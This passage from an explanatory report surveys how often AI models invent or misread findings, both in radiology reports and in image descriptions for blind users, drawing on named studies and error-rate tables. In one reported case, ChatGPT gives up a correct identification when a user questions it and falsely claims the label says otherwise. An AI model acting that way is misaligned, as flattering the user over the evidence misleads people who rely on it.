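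### The "basilar ganglia" case

The best-known error of this kind is the phrase "old left basilar ganglia infarct", which appears in a report on a head CT scan in Google's Med-Gemini paper, dated 6 May 2024. An infarct is tissue that has died for lack of blood. There are no basilar ganglia. The basal ganglia are groups of nerve cells deep in the brain that help to control movement, and the basilar artery supplies the brainstem. Google used the same example in a blog post, now dated 15 May 2024, to show the model finding something that a radiologist had missed.

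Bryan Moore, a neurologist, noticed the error and told Google. The Verge reported on 4 August 2025 that the company changed "basilar" to "basal" in the blog post without saying so, and that its employees told Moore the word was a typo. After he criticised the edit in public, Google restored the original word and added an explanation. The paper still contained the error, with no correction, when the article came out.

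The caption in *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini* (Corrado and Barral, 2024) describes "basilar" as a common mis-transcription of "basal" that the model learned from its training data, and says the error does not change the report's meaning. On this reading, people typing up dictated reports made the mistake first, and the model copied it, as other models copy the word "unchanged".

Critics thought the AI had invented a body part. Maulin Shah, chief medical information officer of the American hospital group Providence, told The Verge, "Two letters, but it's a big deal." Doctors treat a stroke in the basal ganglia very differently from one in the basilar artery, and a reader in a hurry could confuse them. Michael Pencina, chief data scientist at Duke Health, thought a hallucination was much more likely than a typo. Jonathan Chen of Stanford University didn't say which he thought it was,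 and was more worried about how credible such a phrase sounds.

Google is probably right that the phrase refers to the basal ganglia. The words "left" and "ganglia" both fit the basal ganglia, which come in pairs, better than the basilar artery, which runs along the midline. Google first called the error a typo, which is less convincing because the model reproduced a wrong term it had learned, as Google acknowledged in the later caption.

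If the infarct was there, the error is best classed as a misreading, because the model gave the wrong name to something in the image. Google's scientists say it was there, but the original radiologist's report does not mention it. Without the infarct, the whole phrase would be a fabrication. The model's report is also unclear, because its next sentence states that no infarction is visible, which makes sense only if it refers to recent ones.

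### Clinical use and harm to patients

None of these errors came from a system in clinical use:

| Model | What it invented | Status of the model | Where the error appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedVersa | A pneumothorax and a conversation with a physician | Open research model | Retrospective test on emergency patients' films |
| MedGemma | Comparisons, medical information and several diagnoses | Open model for developers | Two research studies and Gichoya's own tests |
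| MAIRA-2 | Comparisons | Open research model | The same retrospective test as MedVersa |
| RadTex | Comparisons | Research model | Test on archived films |
| Med-Gemini | Haematomas, cysts, the depth of a chest and "basilar ganglia" | Research model, not on sale | Google's paper, and for "basilar ganglia" also its blog post |

Med-Gemini may have come closest to being used with patients. Google had a programme for selected outside testers. In August 2025, The Verge took the programme's closure to new applicants as a sign that pilot tests in real medical settings were under way. The "basilar ganglia" error, however, comes from the launch material.

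Two public records of the case document a risk to patients and are not evidence of an injury, though they can give a different impression. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1164* has a standard field for those harmed by a system, which lists patients whose care "could be affected" by undetected errors, but the entry names no injured patient. An automatic classification on the same page places the error after deployment. The machine-written summary in the OECD's *Google's Med-Gemini AI Hallucinates Nonexistent Brain Structure in Medical Paper* (2025) refers to potential harm if such mistakes go unnoticed in hospitals.

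No case described here includes confirmed harm to a patient, but harm would be hard to recognise in hospitals that do use AI-drafted reports. The signed report contains no trace of a false sentence that the radiologist deleted, and one that the radiologist overlooked looks like a human mistake. To tell the difference, an investigator would need the original draft, which the hospital may not have kept.

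The consequences can also take months to appear. If a report calls a growing tumour "stable", the patient may later suffer from the delay, but the disease itself could equally explain the decline. By then, other doctors and software may have repeated the statement. Shah described a case at Providence in which a person recorded a positive cancer test as negative, and an AI tool that read the patient's notes then repeated the wrong result.

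Incident databases depend largely on errors that someone has made public. Incident 1164 is based on a single news article, which was written because Google published the model's report and an outside neurologist read it closely. The paper had more than 50 authors, and medical professionals reviewed it before publication, but none of them caught the mistake. A draft report in a hospital may have only one reader before it enters the patient's record.

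## How often do AI-written radiology reports contain false findings?

To measure how often models invent findings, researchers have them report on hundreds of films and count the errors. Published rates range from 0.3% to 82.3% of reports. The models differ greatly, as do the definitions of an error and the standards researchers compare the reports with. The best specialist models come close to radiologists on serious errors, and in one study a model did better. General-purpose models released through 2025 did far worse.

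### How researchers score a report

The scores that are easiest to compute are based on matching words. ROUGE-L, for example, measures how many words a model's report shares, in the same order, with a radiologist's report on the same film. Suppose the radiologist wrote "There is no left pneumothorax". The sentence "There is a left pneumothorax" matches four of the five words and scores 80%, although it means the opposite. "The left lung has not collapsed" means much the same as the radiologist's sentence but scores only 18%.

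Other software compares findings. The CheXpert labeller marks 14 observations, such as fluid, fracture and pneumothorax, as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned in a report. Comparing the labels of the two reports would expose the false pneumothorax, but not a wrong side or size, and the labeller misses any disease outside its list. RadGraph extracts body parts, observations and the links between them, such as "small" describing "effusion". It can therefore detect a wrong side, but a different wording for the same finding may still lower the score.

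RadFact, which Microsoft introduced with MAIRA-2, uses a language model to compare meaning. It splits both reports into sentences with one finding each, then checks whether each sentence in one report has support in the other:

precision = supported sentences in the model's report ÷ all sentences in the model's report

recall = supported sentences in the radiologist's report ÷ all sentences in the radiologist's report

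Take an invented case. The radiologist wrote: "The heart is normal in size. There is a small left pleural effusion. There is no pneumothorax." The model wrote four sentences:

| Model's sentence | Supported by the radiologist's report? |
|---|---|
| The heart size is normal. | Yes |
| There is a little fluid around the left lung. | Yes |
| There is a small right pneumothorax. | No, the report contradicts it |
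| There is an old fracture of the left sixth rib. | No, the report does not mention it |

The radiologist's report supports two of the model's four sentences, so precision is 50%. The model's report supports two of the radiologist's three sentences, so recall is 67%.

Now suppose the film does show an old rib fracture, which the radiologist saw but did not think worth mentioning. The model's sentence about the fracture is true, but it lowers precision as much as the invented pneumothorax does. If the radiologist had mentioned the fracture, precision and recall would both be 75% for the same film and model report. RadFact also gives every sentence equal weight, regardless of how much it matters for treatment.

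Radiologists can avoid the problem of an incomplete reference by grading a report against the image itself. Many studies use RADPEER, a scale the American College of Radiology developed for checking colleagues' work. A score of 1 means agreement, 2 means an understandable miss, and 3 means an unacceptable miss. The letter b marks a disagreement that is likely to matter clinically. Grading by hand takes far more time than running software, and graders often disagree with one another.

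### MAIRA-X at the Mayo Clinic

*A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* describes an evaluation in which Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic had nine radiologists review 600 chest X-ray studies from 2023. Half of the studies matched the mix of patients expected in intensive care, the emergency department and the wards. The other half all showed at least one tube or line. Each study had its original report and one written by the AI assistant, MAIRA-X. Three radiologists graded each report against the images without knowing who or what had written it. The results cover 561 studies because the other 39 had a missing or invalid review.

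The study defined a critical error as one that doctors need to know about and that could affect a patient's safety or care, such as a missed large effusion or a misplaced line.

| Share of reviews that found | MAIRA-X reports | Original reports |
|---|---|---|
| A critical error | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| Any error that needed correcting | 20.7% | 15.4% |
| At least one omission | 12.7% | 8.0% |
| At least one "sentence error" | 12.3% | 11.0% |

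The difference in critical errors is small but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006).

A sentence error was any fault that a reviewer could correct by changing or deleting an existing sentence, such as an invented finding, a missing detail about severity, a wrong explanation for a real finding, or a denial of a finding that was present. The study therefore gives no separate rate for fabrications, but reviewers identified them in at most 12.3% of cases. The radiologists' original reports had almost as many sentence errors, so MAIRA-X's main weakness by comparison was its omissions.

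Over 80% of the errors were flagged by only one of the three reviewers. For one report, one reviewer noted a minor sentence error, another noted a critical omission, and the third accepted the report unchanged. Either some reviewers missed real errors or others flagged harmless wording, and probably both happened. Residents rated more errors as critical than their senior colleagues did.

The three most senior radiologists then re-examined every report that anyone had flagged as critical and decided by majority. This lowered the share of reports with critical errors to 3.1% for MAIRA-X and 1.2% for the radiologists' original reports, but the ratio between the two rose from 1.5 to about 2.6. The senior radiologists did not re-examine unflagged reports, so this step could only remove critical errors.

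MAIRA-X had favourable conditions, so another hospital might see more errors. Its developers trained it on nearly two million studies from the Mayo Clinic, and it received the side view, the earlier image and report, and the reason for the examination. The paper compares the 4.6% with 18% for an earlier model, Flamingo-CXR, but notes that the patients and reviewers were different.

### Five models in an emergency department

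Lim and colleagues gave their five models much less input, only a single frontal film. Three graders assessed the reports for 478 patients, which gave 1,434 assessments for each model and for the original reports. Every patient also had a CT scan on the same day, so the researchers could check individual findings against a much better image of the chest.

The table gives the study's hallucination rate and the share of reports with the worst RADPEER grade, 3b. The last three columns, which come from the study's specificity figures, show how often a report mentioned a finding when the patient's CT scan did not show it.

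| Source of report | Hallucination | Grade 3b | False lung opacity | False fluid around the lung | False enlarged heart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 0.1% | 13.9% | 14.9% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| AIRead | 0.3% | 5.3% | 29.4% | 8.0% | 22.1% |
| MedGemma | 5.4% | 16.8% | 52.5% | 25.0% | 18.9% |
| Lingshu | 11.0% | 43.0% | 10.9% | 9.8% | 38.5% |
| MedVersa | 12.3% | 25.9% | 13.1% | 2.9% | 12.7% |
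| MAIRA-2 | 17.4% | 24.5% | 17.2% | 8.7% | 14.4% |

The hallucination column uses the study's narrow definition, which covers invented comparisons and measurements but not false findings, so a model with a low rate may still report false findings often. MAIRA-2 had the highest rate, but it was run without the patient's earlier exam, which it normally takes as input. AIRead's rate was 0.3%, yet it reported lung opacities in 29.4% of the patients who had none on CT, twice the radiologists' rate.

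More false alarms often went with fewer misses. AIRead reported 77.8% of the lung opacities that were visible on CT, MedGemma 76.7% and the radiologists 60.7%. Lingshu had the fewest false opacities but found only 16.3% of the real ones.

The CT comparison has some limitations. In about half of the films, the X-ray beam passed from front to back, which makes the heart look larger than it is. Radiologists allow for this, and they may also have left slightly enlarged hearts out of their terse reports. The software that extracted findings from all the reports may have made mistakes. Some radiologists may have seen the CT scan before they finished their report, which would have improved their results.

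Graders found serious errors less often in AIRead's reports than in the radiologists' reports. Trainees had written about three-quarters of the radiologists' reports, but AIRead also did better than the fully qualified radiologists. Graders gave a 3b to 4.4% of AIRead's reports and 15.8% of the qualified radiologists' reports. A doctors' strike had increased the qualified radiologists' workload at the time.

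There are other reasons to be careful with this result. In the preprint by Lim and colleagues, both senior authors list an affiliation with AIRead's developer, Soombit.ai. The graders did not know the source of a report, but its length must often have given them a clue. They also hardly agreed on which AIRead reports deserved a 3b. The preprint's supplement gives a kappa of 0.07, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Kappa tends to be low for rare events, but for hallucinations across all sources it was 0.67. It is easier for graders to agree that a single film does not support the word "unchanged" than to agree on how serious a missed finding is.

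### More findings and more false alarms

Eui Jin Hwang and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital found the same trade-off in a larger study of an earlier Soombit.ai model, KARA-CXR, published in *Radiology* in September 2025. According to ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026), the study included 1,539 people from an intensive care unit, an emergency department, health check-ups and a public collection of outpatient X-rays. The comparison with radiologists' reports excluded the intensive care patients.

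Seven chest radiologists accepted 88.4% of the model's reports and 89.2% of the radiologists' reports with at most minor changes. They accepted 66.8% of the model's reports and 75.7% of the radiologists' without any changes. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* also gives results for "referable" abnormalities, those that call for further medical attention. The model's reports identified 81.2% of the films with such an abnormality (the sensitivity), compared with 59.4% for the radiologists' reports. The model's reports gave false alarms for 19.0% of films without one (a specificity of 81.0%), about three times the radiologists' rate of 6.4% (a specificity of 93.6%).

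The model's alarms are more reliable when more of the patients are ill. Suppose a clinic takes 1,000 films at health check-ups and 100 of them show a referable abnormality. At the rates above, the model would raise 81 correct alarms and 171 false ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false. Radiologists would raise 59 correct alarms and 58 false ones. In an emergency department where 500 of 1,000 films were abnormal, the model would raise 406 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about one-fifth of its alarms would be false.

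The earliest of the three studies of this company's models found a smaller difference in false findings. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Clinical Value of a Domain-specific Multimodal Generative AI Model* (Hong, Ham and colleagues, 2025), four radiologists graded reports on 2,145 films, giving 8,580 ratings for each source of reports. The model was an early version of AIRead. The graders would have signed 70.5% of its reports without changes, compared with 73.3% of the reports written by radiologists. The model detected 181 of 190 cases of pneumothorax.

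In this study, false findings appeared in 11.3% of ratings for the model and 9.7% for radiologists, according to a systematic review by Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*. The review's text gives the count behind the 11.3% as 1,527 of 8,580, which would be 17.8%, but one of its tables gives 971, which is 11.3%. The review also gives 1,527 as the number of missed findings in radiologists' reports, so someone probably copied it into the wrong place.

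The review covers 101 studies but gives no average error rate, because no two measured the same outcome in compatible ways. It rated none of them at low risk of bias. Only 36 reported any outcome of direct clinical interest, such as errors, acceptance by experts or time spent. Many of the others relied on scores that measure similarity of wording.

### HalluCXR and its 44,888 errors

The highest rates come from *HalluCXR*, in which 61.9% to 82.3% of outputs contained at least one error, depending on the model. Two researchers at King's College London tested six models on 856 frontal chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, using three different prompts for each X-ray, for a total of 15,408 outputs. Two of the models were general-purpose commercial ones, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, and three were open. The sixth, BiomedCLIP, which picks findings from a list instead of writing text, had the lowest rate.

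| Type of error | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated finding | 22,560 | 50.3% |
| Omitted finding | 13,542 | 30.2% |
| Faulty reasoning | 2,921 | 6.5% |
| Wrong severity | 1,888 | 4.2% |
| Invented detail | 1,311 | 2.9% |
| Wrong side or location | 1,299 | 2.9% |
| Generic template text | 1,218 | 2.7% |
| Self-contradiction | 149 | 0.3% |

For GPT-5.1, the count includes only fabrications and omissions, so the other six types are somewhat too low.

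For the common findings that models over-reported, the fabrication rates were 29.6% for lung opacity, 28.2% for fluid around the lung and 24.1% for an enlarged heart. Models missed 75.0% of fractures and 71.2% of pneumothorax cases. These two figures come from only 18 and 21 films, but the specialist model found a much larger share of pneumothorax cases (181 of 190).

The error rate depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. GPT-5.1 made an error in 86.9% of outputs when asked to describe all visible findings, 96.5% when asked for a differential diagnosis, and 29.8% when asked whether one particular finding was present. A differential diagnosis lists diseases that might explain an image, and the patient has few of them. The software searched for the names of findings and allowed for denials such as "no evidence of", but it may well have counted a disease as fabricated when the model had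 listed it only as a possibility. The rate for describing findings is a better guide to errors in draft reports, although it was also high, at 81.7 to 97.2% for the models that write text.

The low error rates for yes/no questions are misleading too. The correct answer was "yes" for 79% of these questions, so a model that always answered "yes" would be wrong only 21% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash was wrong 20.8% of the time, and LLaVA-NeXT, one of the open models, 20.9%. After correcting for the imbalance, Gemini's accuracy was 52.7% and LLaVA-NeXT's was 50.0%, the same as guessing. GPT-5.1 had a higher error rate than either, but its corrected accuracy was the best of the six models at 74.2%.

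The automatic judging probably inflated the counts in the table, as well as the finding that 36.4 to 80.2% of a model's outputs contained a clinically dangerous error. A version of Gemini sorted the errors by type and severity for every model except GPT-5.1, whose errors were found by the keyword search. Two of the researchers checked 210 of the outputs that Gemini judged. They found no error in 38, but Gemini reported errors in 34 of those 38. The keyword search agreed much better with the human checks.

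Both methods also depended on labels that software had extracted from the original reports. If a radiologist wrote "atelectasis" (collapsed lung tissue) and the model called the same patch an opacity, the search could record both an omission and a fabrication. *HalluCXR* is good evidence that general-purpose models often describe disease that is not there, but its percentages do not measure the share of draft reports that would mislead a doctor. In the same study, having the six models vote on each finding removed most fabrications but caused more omissions.

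### Why the rates differ so much

The type of model matters most. Hong and colleagues also gave their films to GPT-4V, and the same four radiologists would have signed 29.6% of its reports, compared with 70.5% for the specialist model. They ranked GPT-4V's report last of the three in 73.6% of ratings. Since the films, graders and scale were the same, the gap reflects the models. However, training on chest X-rays does not guarantee good reports, as Lingshu's results show.

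Error rates also depend on the patients. *RadMatch* (2026) introduces a method for matching the findings in a model's report with those in a radiologist's, and applies it to ten chest X-ray models. The best models made 0.37 significant errors per report on IU-Xray, a public collection of mostly normal films, and 2.08 on MIMIC-CXR, which covers emergency and hospital patients. That is more than five times as many errors, but the MIMIC-CXR reports also contained more than four times as many significant findings, averaging 2.9 against 0.65. Per significant finding, the models made 0.57 errors on IU-Xray and 0.72 on MIMIC-CXR, so most of the difference in errors per report comes from how ill the patients were.

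A model can also keep its rate of false statements low by stating less. In *RadMatch*'s tests on CT scans, NV-Reason-CT gave a size for only 13 of the 1,852 findings for which the radiologist had given one. Another model, nnFoundationViT, gave a size for most of them, but only 58% of its sizes were right. NV-Reason-CT would look better in a count of false measurements, even though it omitted nearly all the sizes. Longer outputs also have more chances to be wrong. In *HalluCXR*, outputs with errors averaged 1,297 characters, and those without averaged 402.

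The rate also depends on how a study defines an error. MedVersa's invented pneumothorax would count in *HalluCXR* but not towards the Seoul study's hallucination rate. The rate depends on the reference report too. The Mayo reviewers found at least one error in about 15% of the original reports, so using those reports as the reference would penalize a model for being right where the original was wrong.

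All of these rates are for uncorrected drafts. Huang and colleagues studied drafts in daily use and found that reports radiologists finished with the model's help were rated just as clinically accurate as reports written without it.

The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) presents a specialist model and compares it with newer general-purpose models, including individual cases from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and a Gemini model. In one case, an X-ray showed a fracture of the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist. GPT-5.4 described a soft-tissue mass and intact bones, Gemini described a tumour of a tendon sheath, and Claude described a fracture of a different bone.

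Another film showed countless tumours that had spread to both lungs. Given only the image, all three general-purpose models diagnosed pneumonia or COVID-19. When the prompt included the patient's history, Gemini and Claude correctly identified the spread of cancer, but GPT-5.4 still reported pneumonia. The developers chose these cases to show the strengths of their own model, so an error rate can't be calculated from them. It is also unclear how much Gemini and Claude relied on the film to identify the tumours and how much they inferred from the history.

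## What have blind users been told that was not there, and how often?

Description apps have given blind people wrong medicine doses, the wrong brands of food and directions to a staircase that did not exist. In a two-week study of everyday use, an app gave false information in reply to 22% of the questions that could be answered from the photograph. Misreadings seem to be more common than fabrications, although the studies rarely count the two separately.

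### The first users of Be My AI

Be My Eyes began testing Be My AI in March 2023 with nearly 200 blind and low-vision people. By September, the group had grown to 16,000 people requesting an average of 25,000 descriptions a day, according to OpenAI's system card. The tester who was told about a nonexistent menu item was in this group. Testers noticed that errors became rarer and less serious during the test and that the app got better at reading text. The system card gives no error rate, but if 1% of descriptions had contained an error, that would have been 250 faulty descriptions a day.

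Xie and colleagues interviewed 14 later users, four of whom had come across details that Be My AI had made up. It told one woman about an object behind her that nobody could find. It told another about objects next to her dogs at home, but she knew the room well enough to tell that the objects were not there. Three people said the app had got someone's gender wrong or left it out, in one case because the photograph hid a ponytail and the hair looked short.

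Four out of 14 is a share of people, each of whom had used the app many times, so it does not measure how often a single description is wrong.

### A count from daily life

The diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues gives an error rate for a description app. It ran from October to December 2024 with 13 blind people and seven with low vision, all experienced users of such apps. The researchers compared the app's output with the photographs, so they could count errors that the participants never noticed.

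They first scored the one-sentence descriptions that GPT-4o wrote for each new photograph. A description scored 3 if it had no hallucinations, 2 if it had one, and 1 if it had two or more. The average was 2.9. In total, 505 descriptions (91.8%) scored 3, 41 scored 2 and four scored 1, so about one in twelve contained a false detail. In one of the worst, the model described a charger for watch batteries as a dial for adjusting volume or light. Omissions did not lower the score, so a vague description could still score 3.

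The participants then asked 626 questions. The researchers judged that the photograph contained enough information to answer 549 of them, including 156 about text or graphics.

| Response | All answerable questions | Questions about text or graphics |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, or incomplete but free of errors | 346 (63.0%) | 64 (41.0%) |
| Partly or wholly false | 122 (22.2%) | 54 (34.6%) |
| Abstention | 59 (10.8%) | 28 (17.9%) |
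| No reply, or a reply that ignored the question | 22 (4.0%) | 10 (6.4%) |

These percentages include questions the model did not answer, so they understate how often its answers were wrong. Of the 468 answers it gave, 26% contained false information. For text and graphics, the figure was 54 of 118, or 46%.

The table also leaves out 77 questions that could not be answered from the photograph, for example because it was too blurred. Any definite answer to one of those would have been a guess.

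Most of the model's refusals to answer were about privacy, so they did little to prevent errors. It refused to read one participant's mail but read out a letter with details of another participant's salary. When print was illegible, it usually still gave a confident answer.

### Misreadings and fabrications

The diary study's count of false answers includes both misreadings and fabrications. Most of its examples involving text are misreadings. Besides the medicine doses and the aeroplane seat, the model got addresses, oven temperatures, cooking times and portion sizes wrong. It also gave wrong answers to about a third of the 21 questions about where something was.

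The model also fabricated details. For example, when a man changing the ink in his office printer asked how to explain the process to a blind person, it described built-in braille markings that the printer did not have.

Blind and low-vision users seem to encounter completely made-up descriptions less often than incomplete or partly correct ones. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 86 of them about errors in descriptions of packaged products. On a scale from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently), completely made-up descriptions averaged 2.7, partly correct ones 3.3, and those that lacked critical information 3.8.

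The survey's respondents could report only the errors they noticed. Some had heard boots described as food and green beans as spark plugs, which anyone holding the item would question. A wrong cooking time is much easier to miss, so the survey probably understates misreadings more than fabrications.

### Why answers fail more often than descriptions

A model's first description of a photograph doesn't have to include every detail. For example, it can name a box of pasta and leave out the small print. If the user then asks for the cooking time, the answer depends on one small detail that the photograph may barely show.

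Users may also ask about something the photograph does not show. One participant asked, "How many grams of sugar per serving does this have?" If the nutrition panel is out of view, the model can still give a typical figure.

The results fit this explanation. The model gave fully correct answers to 77% of questions about visible features, such as the colour of a shirt, which usually fills a large part of the photograph, but it did far worse on questions about text. Users were also more likely to ask about things the first description had left out, which made their questions harder.

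Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suggest two other causes. One is that models become less reliable as conversations grow longer. That can explain only a little here, because participants asked an average of 1.7 questions per conversation. The other is training on human ratings, which may reward an answer that seems helpful over an admission of doubt. This is plausible, but the study did not test it.

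### Trust, satisfaction and what users gain

Participants rated the app after 446 of their 551 uses. Satisfaction averaged 4.13 out of 5 and trust 3.76, where 3 meant "somewhat trustworthy" and 4 meant "trustworthy". Only 26 of the trust ratings (6%) were below 3.

That is a small number beside a 22% rate of false answers, but the two figures measure different things. A rating covers a whole use of the app, and in about a third of uses the participant asked no question. Low ratings usually followed an error that the participant had noticed, for instance by acting on the answer or asking a sighted person. A wrong dose that nobody noticed could get the same rating as a correct one. Users' trust therefore depends heavily on how they check descriptions.

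The ratings also reflect real improvement. In an earlier diary study by the same group, users of an app with older captioning software rated their satisfaction at 2.76 out of 5 on average. Only 32% of the 316 descriptions matched what a person would have said about the scene.

Participants found many uses for the newer app. A Paralympic athlete used it to check that her guide dog was still nearby while she ran on a treadmill. A man moving house photographed his boxes and asked which one held a particular delivery. A potter had 46 conversations with it, more than anyone else, many of them to learn how his clay sculptures would look to sighted people. Another man asked about the buttons above his aeroplane seat. The answer was inaccurate, but it helped him begin to understand the panel, and he thought this kind of information could be life-changing.

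Users of Be My AI describe similar gains. Seven of the 14 people Xie and colleagues interviewed said it made them more aware of their surroundings, and one found his dropped earphones after the app told him they were between his feet. OpenAI quotes a beta tester who had "never emotionally understood the power of a picture before this service". Privacy is another advantage. In the survey by Garg and colleagues, 48 of 86 people said they would mostly or almost always use AI alone when personal privacy mattered most, often because they would be embarrassed to ask a person.

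### Live video

Live video lets users ask about what the camera currently shows without taking a photograph. Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025) tested the version of ChatGPT's live video chat that OpenAI released in December 2024, in *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*. Eight blind and low-vision people tried tasks such as telling spice bottles apart, finding an umbrella in a room and locating a lift. Two researchers walked with them to keep them safe. The study describes errors but does not count them.

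ChatGPT said there was a staircase behind one participant, but the researchers' video showed that there was none. It also said the umbrella was inside a bed, and it asked another participant whether the umbrella might be on a coat rack. The room had no bed or coat rack.

Some answers came from general knowledge instead of the camera. A woman held up two seasoning bottles with no ingredients list in view and asked for the ingredients three times. Each time ChatGPT listed what such seasonings usually contain, and finally it asked whether she could read the label herself. When another participant asked about the calories in some cartons of juice, ChatGPT gave a typical range of 150 to 170 per serving, but the cartons on the table had 35 or 100.

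ChatGPT also directed a participant facing a wooden door towards a lift behind it. When she asked why, it answered, "I assumed it based on typical building layouts." A model's explanation of its own reasoning is weak evidence of how it produced an answer, but this one is consistent with the other errors.

Users could also make the model change a correct answer by questioning it. ChatGPT correctly identified the scent of two spray bottles as ruby grapefruit. When the participant asked if it was sure the scent was not peppermint citrus, ChatGPT changed its answer and falsely claimed that peppermint citrus was printed on the label.

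Several participants asked whether ChatGPT could keep describing the scene as they moved the camera. It replied that it could, but then did not speak again until they asked another question. One woman had to ask "Do you see the umbrella?" eighteen times before she found it.

The system worked better when the object was still and in clear view. It compared three chocolate bar labels and picked out the bar with the most cocoa, and it told a man to tilt a wrapper to reduce the glare before reading it to him. A woman with some sight reached a building's entrance by following the system's advice to head for the bright area.

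False details can waste a lot of effort when the user has to find things by touch. *Lost in Instructions* (2026) studied blind people who used AI-rewritten manuals to assemble and operate products. Participants searched for two curved mesh panels and an AM/PM slider that did not exist, and listened for a click that never came. A sighted person could have compared the instructions with the parts at a glance.

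In *Sighted by Default* (2025), a set of interviews with blind and low-vision people, one participant warned against AI that "supplements the parts it can't see" without telling the user. Participants wanted assistants to state their uncertainty.

### What blur, framing and rotation do to accuracy

In a hospital, a trained radiographer positions the patient and can repeat a poor X-ray. Blind people take their own photographs and cannot see whether the label is in the frame. In the survey by Garg and colleagues, two-thirds of those who answered the question said taking a good photograph was the hardest part of getting a description.

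Garg and colleagues had four models caption 1,859 photographs that blind people had taken of household products. Sighted researchers had identified the product in each one, sometimes with the help of pictures online. A caption counted as correct only if it gave the product, the brand and the variety without a serious error.

| Problem with the photograph | Photographs | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 | Molmo |
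|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Poor framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Blur and poor framing | 242 | 71.1% | 67.8% | 36.4% | 35.5% |
| Blur, poor framing and rotation | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |
| All photographs with problems | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |

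GPT-4.1 wrote about 65 correct captions for every incorrect one on clear photographs, but fewer than four on photographs whose only flaw was blur. The most damaging flaw was rotation for Molmo and poor framing for Gemini.

A small difference between photographs could decide whether a model identified a product. All four models failed to identify a box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, in a blurred, sideways photograph that cut off half of the initial M. Three of them identified it in a second photograph that was just as blurred and rotated but showed the whole M.

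A caption can count as incorrect because it omits something, even if it makes no false claim. Llama described a box of Chewy Lemonhead & Friends sweets as "Lemon Head" and failed because it left out the rest of the name. The percentages therefore mix omissions with misreadings and fabrications.

Some captions invented a great deal. Gemini described a blurred can of kidney beans as strawberries in syrup and quoted words from a label that did not exist. Molmo described the yellow lid of a tea capsule as a box of butter and included the manufacturer's postal address. When the brand name was out of frame in a picture of Sprite Zero, three models called the drink Pepsi and GPT-4.1 called it Dr Pepper.

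The models probably defaulted to familiar brands in some of these cases. Gemini identified a box of granola bars as Quaker, even though its own caption quoted the actual brand, Select Choice, from the front of the box.

The everyday error rate depends on how many poor photographs people take, which this test did not measure. Garg and colleagues excluded photographs with even mild faults from the clear set and chose poor ones whose faults were obvious to at least four of five people. The prompt also told the models to avoid vague language, which may have encouraged them to guess. Still, the comparison between clear and poor photographs is strong evidence that a model's score on clear ones overstates how well it will serve blind users.

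### Questions that the image cannot answer

Even a clear picture may not contain what the user wants to know. In *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*, Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025) tested this with 882 questions they wrote about 98 videos recorded by blind and low-vision people. Some of the questions were about things the video did not show, and the right response was to say that the video gave too little information.

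Seven models averaged only 7.7 to 17.7 out of 100 on these questions, as judged by another language model. They scored 56 to 78 on questions about the colour, shape or number of objects, and 46 to 64 on questions about position. One model answered "Amazon" when asked what was written on a parcel, though the video did not show the writing. Telling the models to admit uncertainty helped only to a limited extent, and some then declined questions they could have answered.

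The same paper tested nine models on photographs and questions from blind users, in English and 34 other languages. Accuracy was 40 to 76% in English and averaged 17 to 45% in the other languages. PaliGemma, the best model in English, fell from 75.6% to 16.9%. Part of this drop came from replying in English to questions in other languages, so it exaggerates how much worse the model was at interpreting the photographs. A correct answer in English would still not help a user who speaks no English.

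Models also scored lower on equipment made for blind people, such as braille displays (21 to 44), than on everyday objects (52 to 70). One model called a liquid level indicator a measuring cup. Only one of eight models could read braille from an image.

Hildebrandt (2026) reports on this research in *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* and counts 13 models, but the paper lists 12. Anders Søgaard, one of the researchers, says in the article that "the most difficult questions receive the most confident answers". The researchers did not measure how confident the answers sounded, so the paper supports the weaker claim that models rarely indicate when they lack the information. All 12 were open models from 2025 or earlier, and most were small, so their scores do not give an error rate for the commercial apps.

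### Near misses and possible harm

SmarterArticles' *When Help Makes Things Up* (2026) quotes a participant in research by the American Foundation for the Blind who asked an AI tool how to use a medicine. The tool answered "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day", but the product was a tube of skin medication. The participant recognised the mistake at once. Another participant used AI to read tax forms and avoided serious filing errors only by checking with a person.

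Respondents to the survey by Garg and colleagues had similar experiences. One person's app gave medicine names completely different from those on the packets. Another's described canned pears as canned peaches, and her husband is very allergic to peaches. That error would only have kept him from eating safe fruit, but mistaking peaches for pears could have made him seriously ill.

One error may have led a respondent to take too little of a medicine. The respondent became suspicious because the prescription was taking far too long to finish, and called the pharmacy to check. The survey does not record the dose or any effect on the person's health. Someone else used the wrong kind of lotion and did not know it had left white marks on their skin until another person mentioned it.

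None of these accounts includes a confirmed serious injury, but they come only from people who discovered the error. A user at home may not have kept the photograph or the answer, whereas a hospital stores its X-rays.

Be My Eyes warns against using Be My AI for prescriptions and allergens, yet 39 of the 86 respondents said they would mostly or almost always use only AI to read a medicine label. Someone who lives alone may otherwise have to show the label to a stranger or wait for help.

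### Newer models and smart glasses

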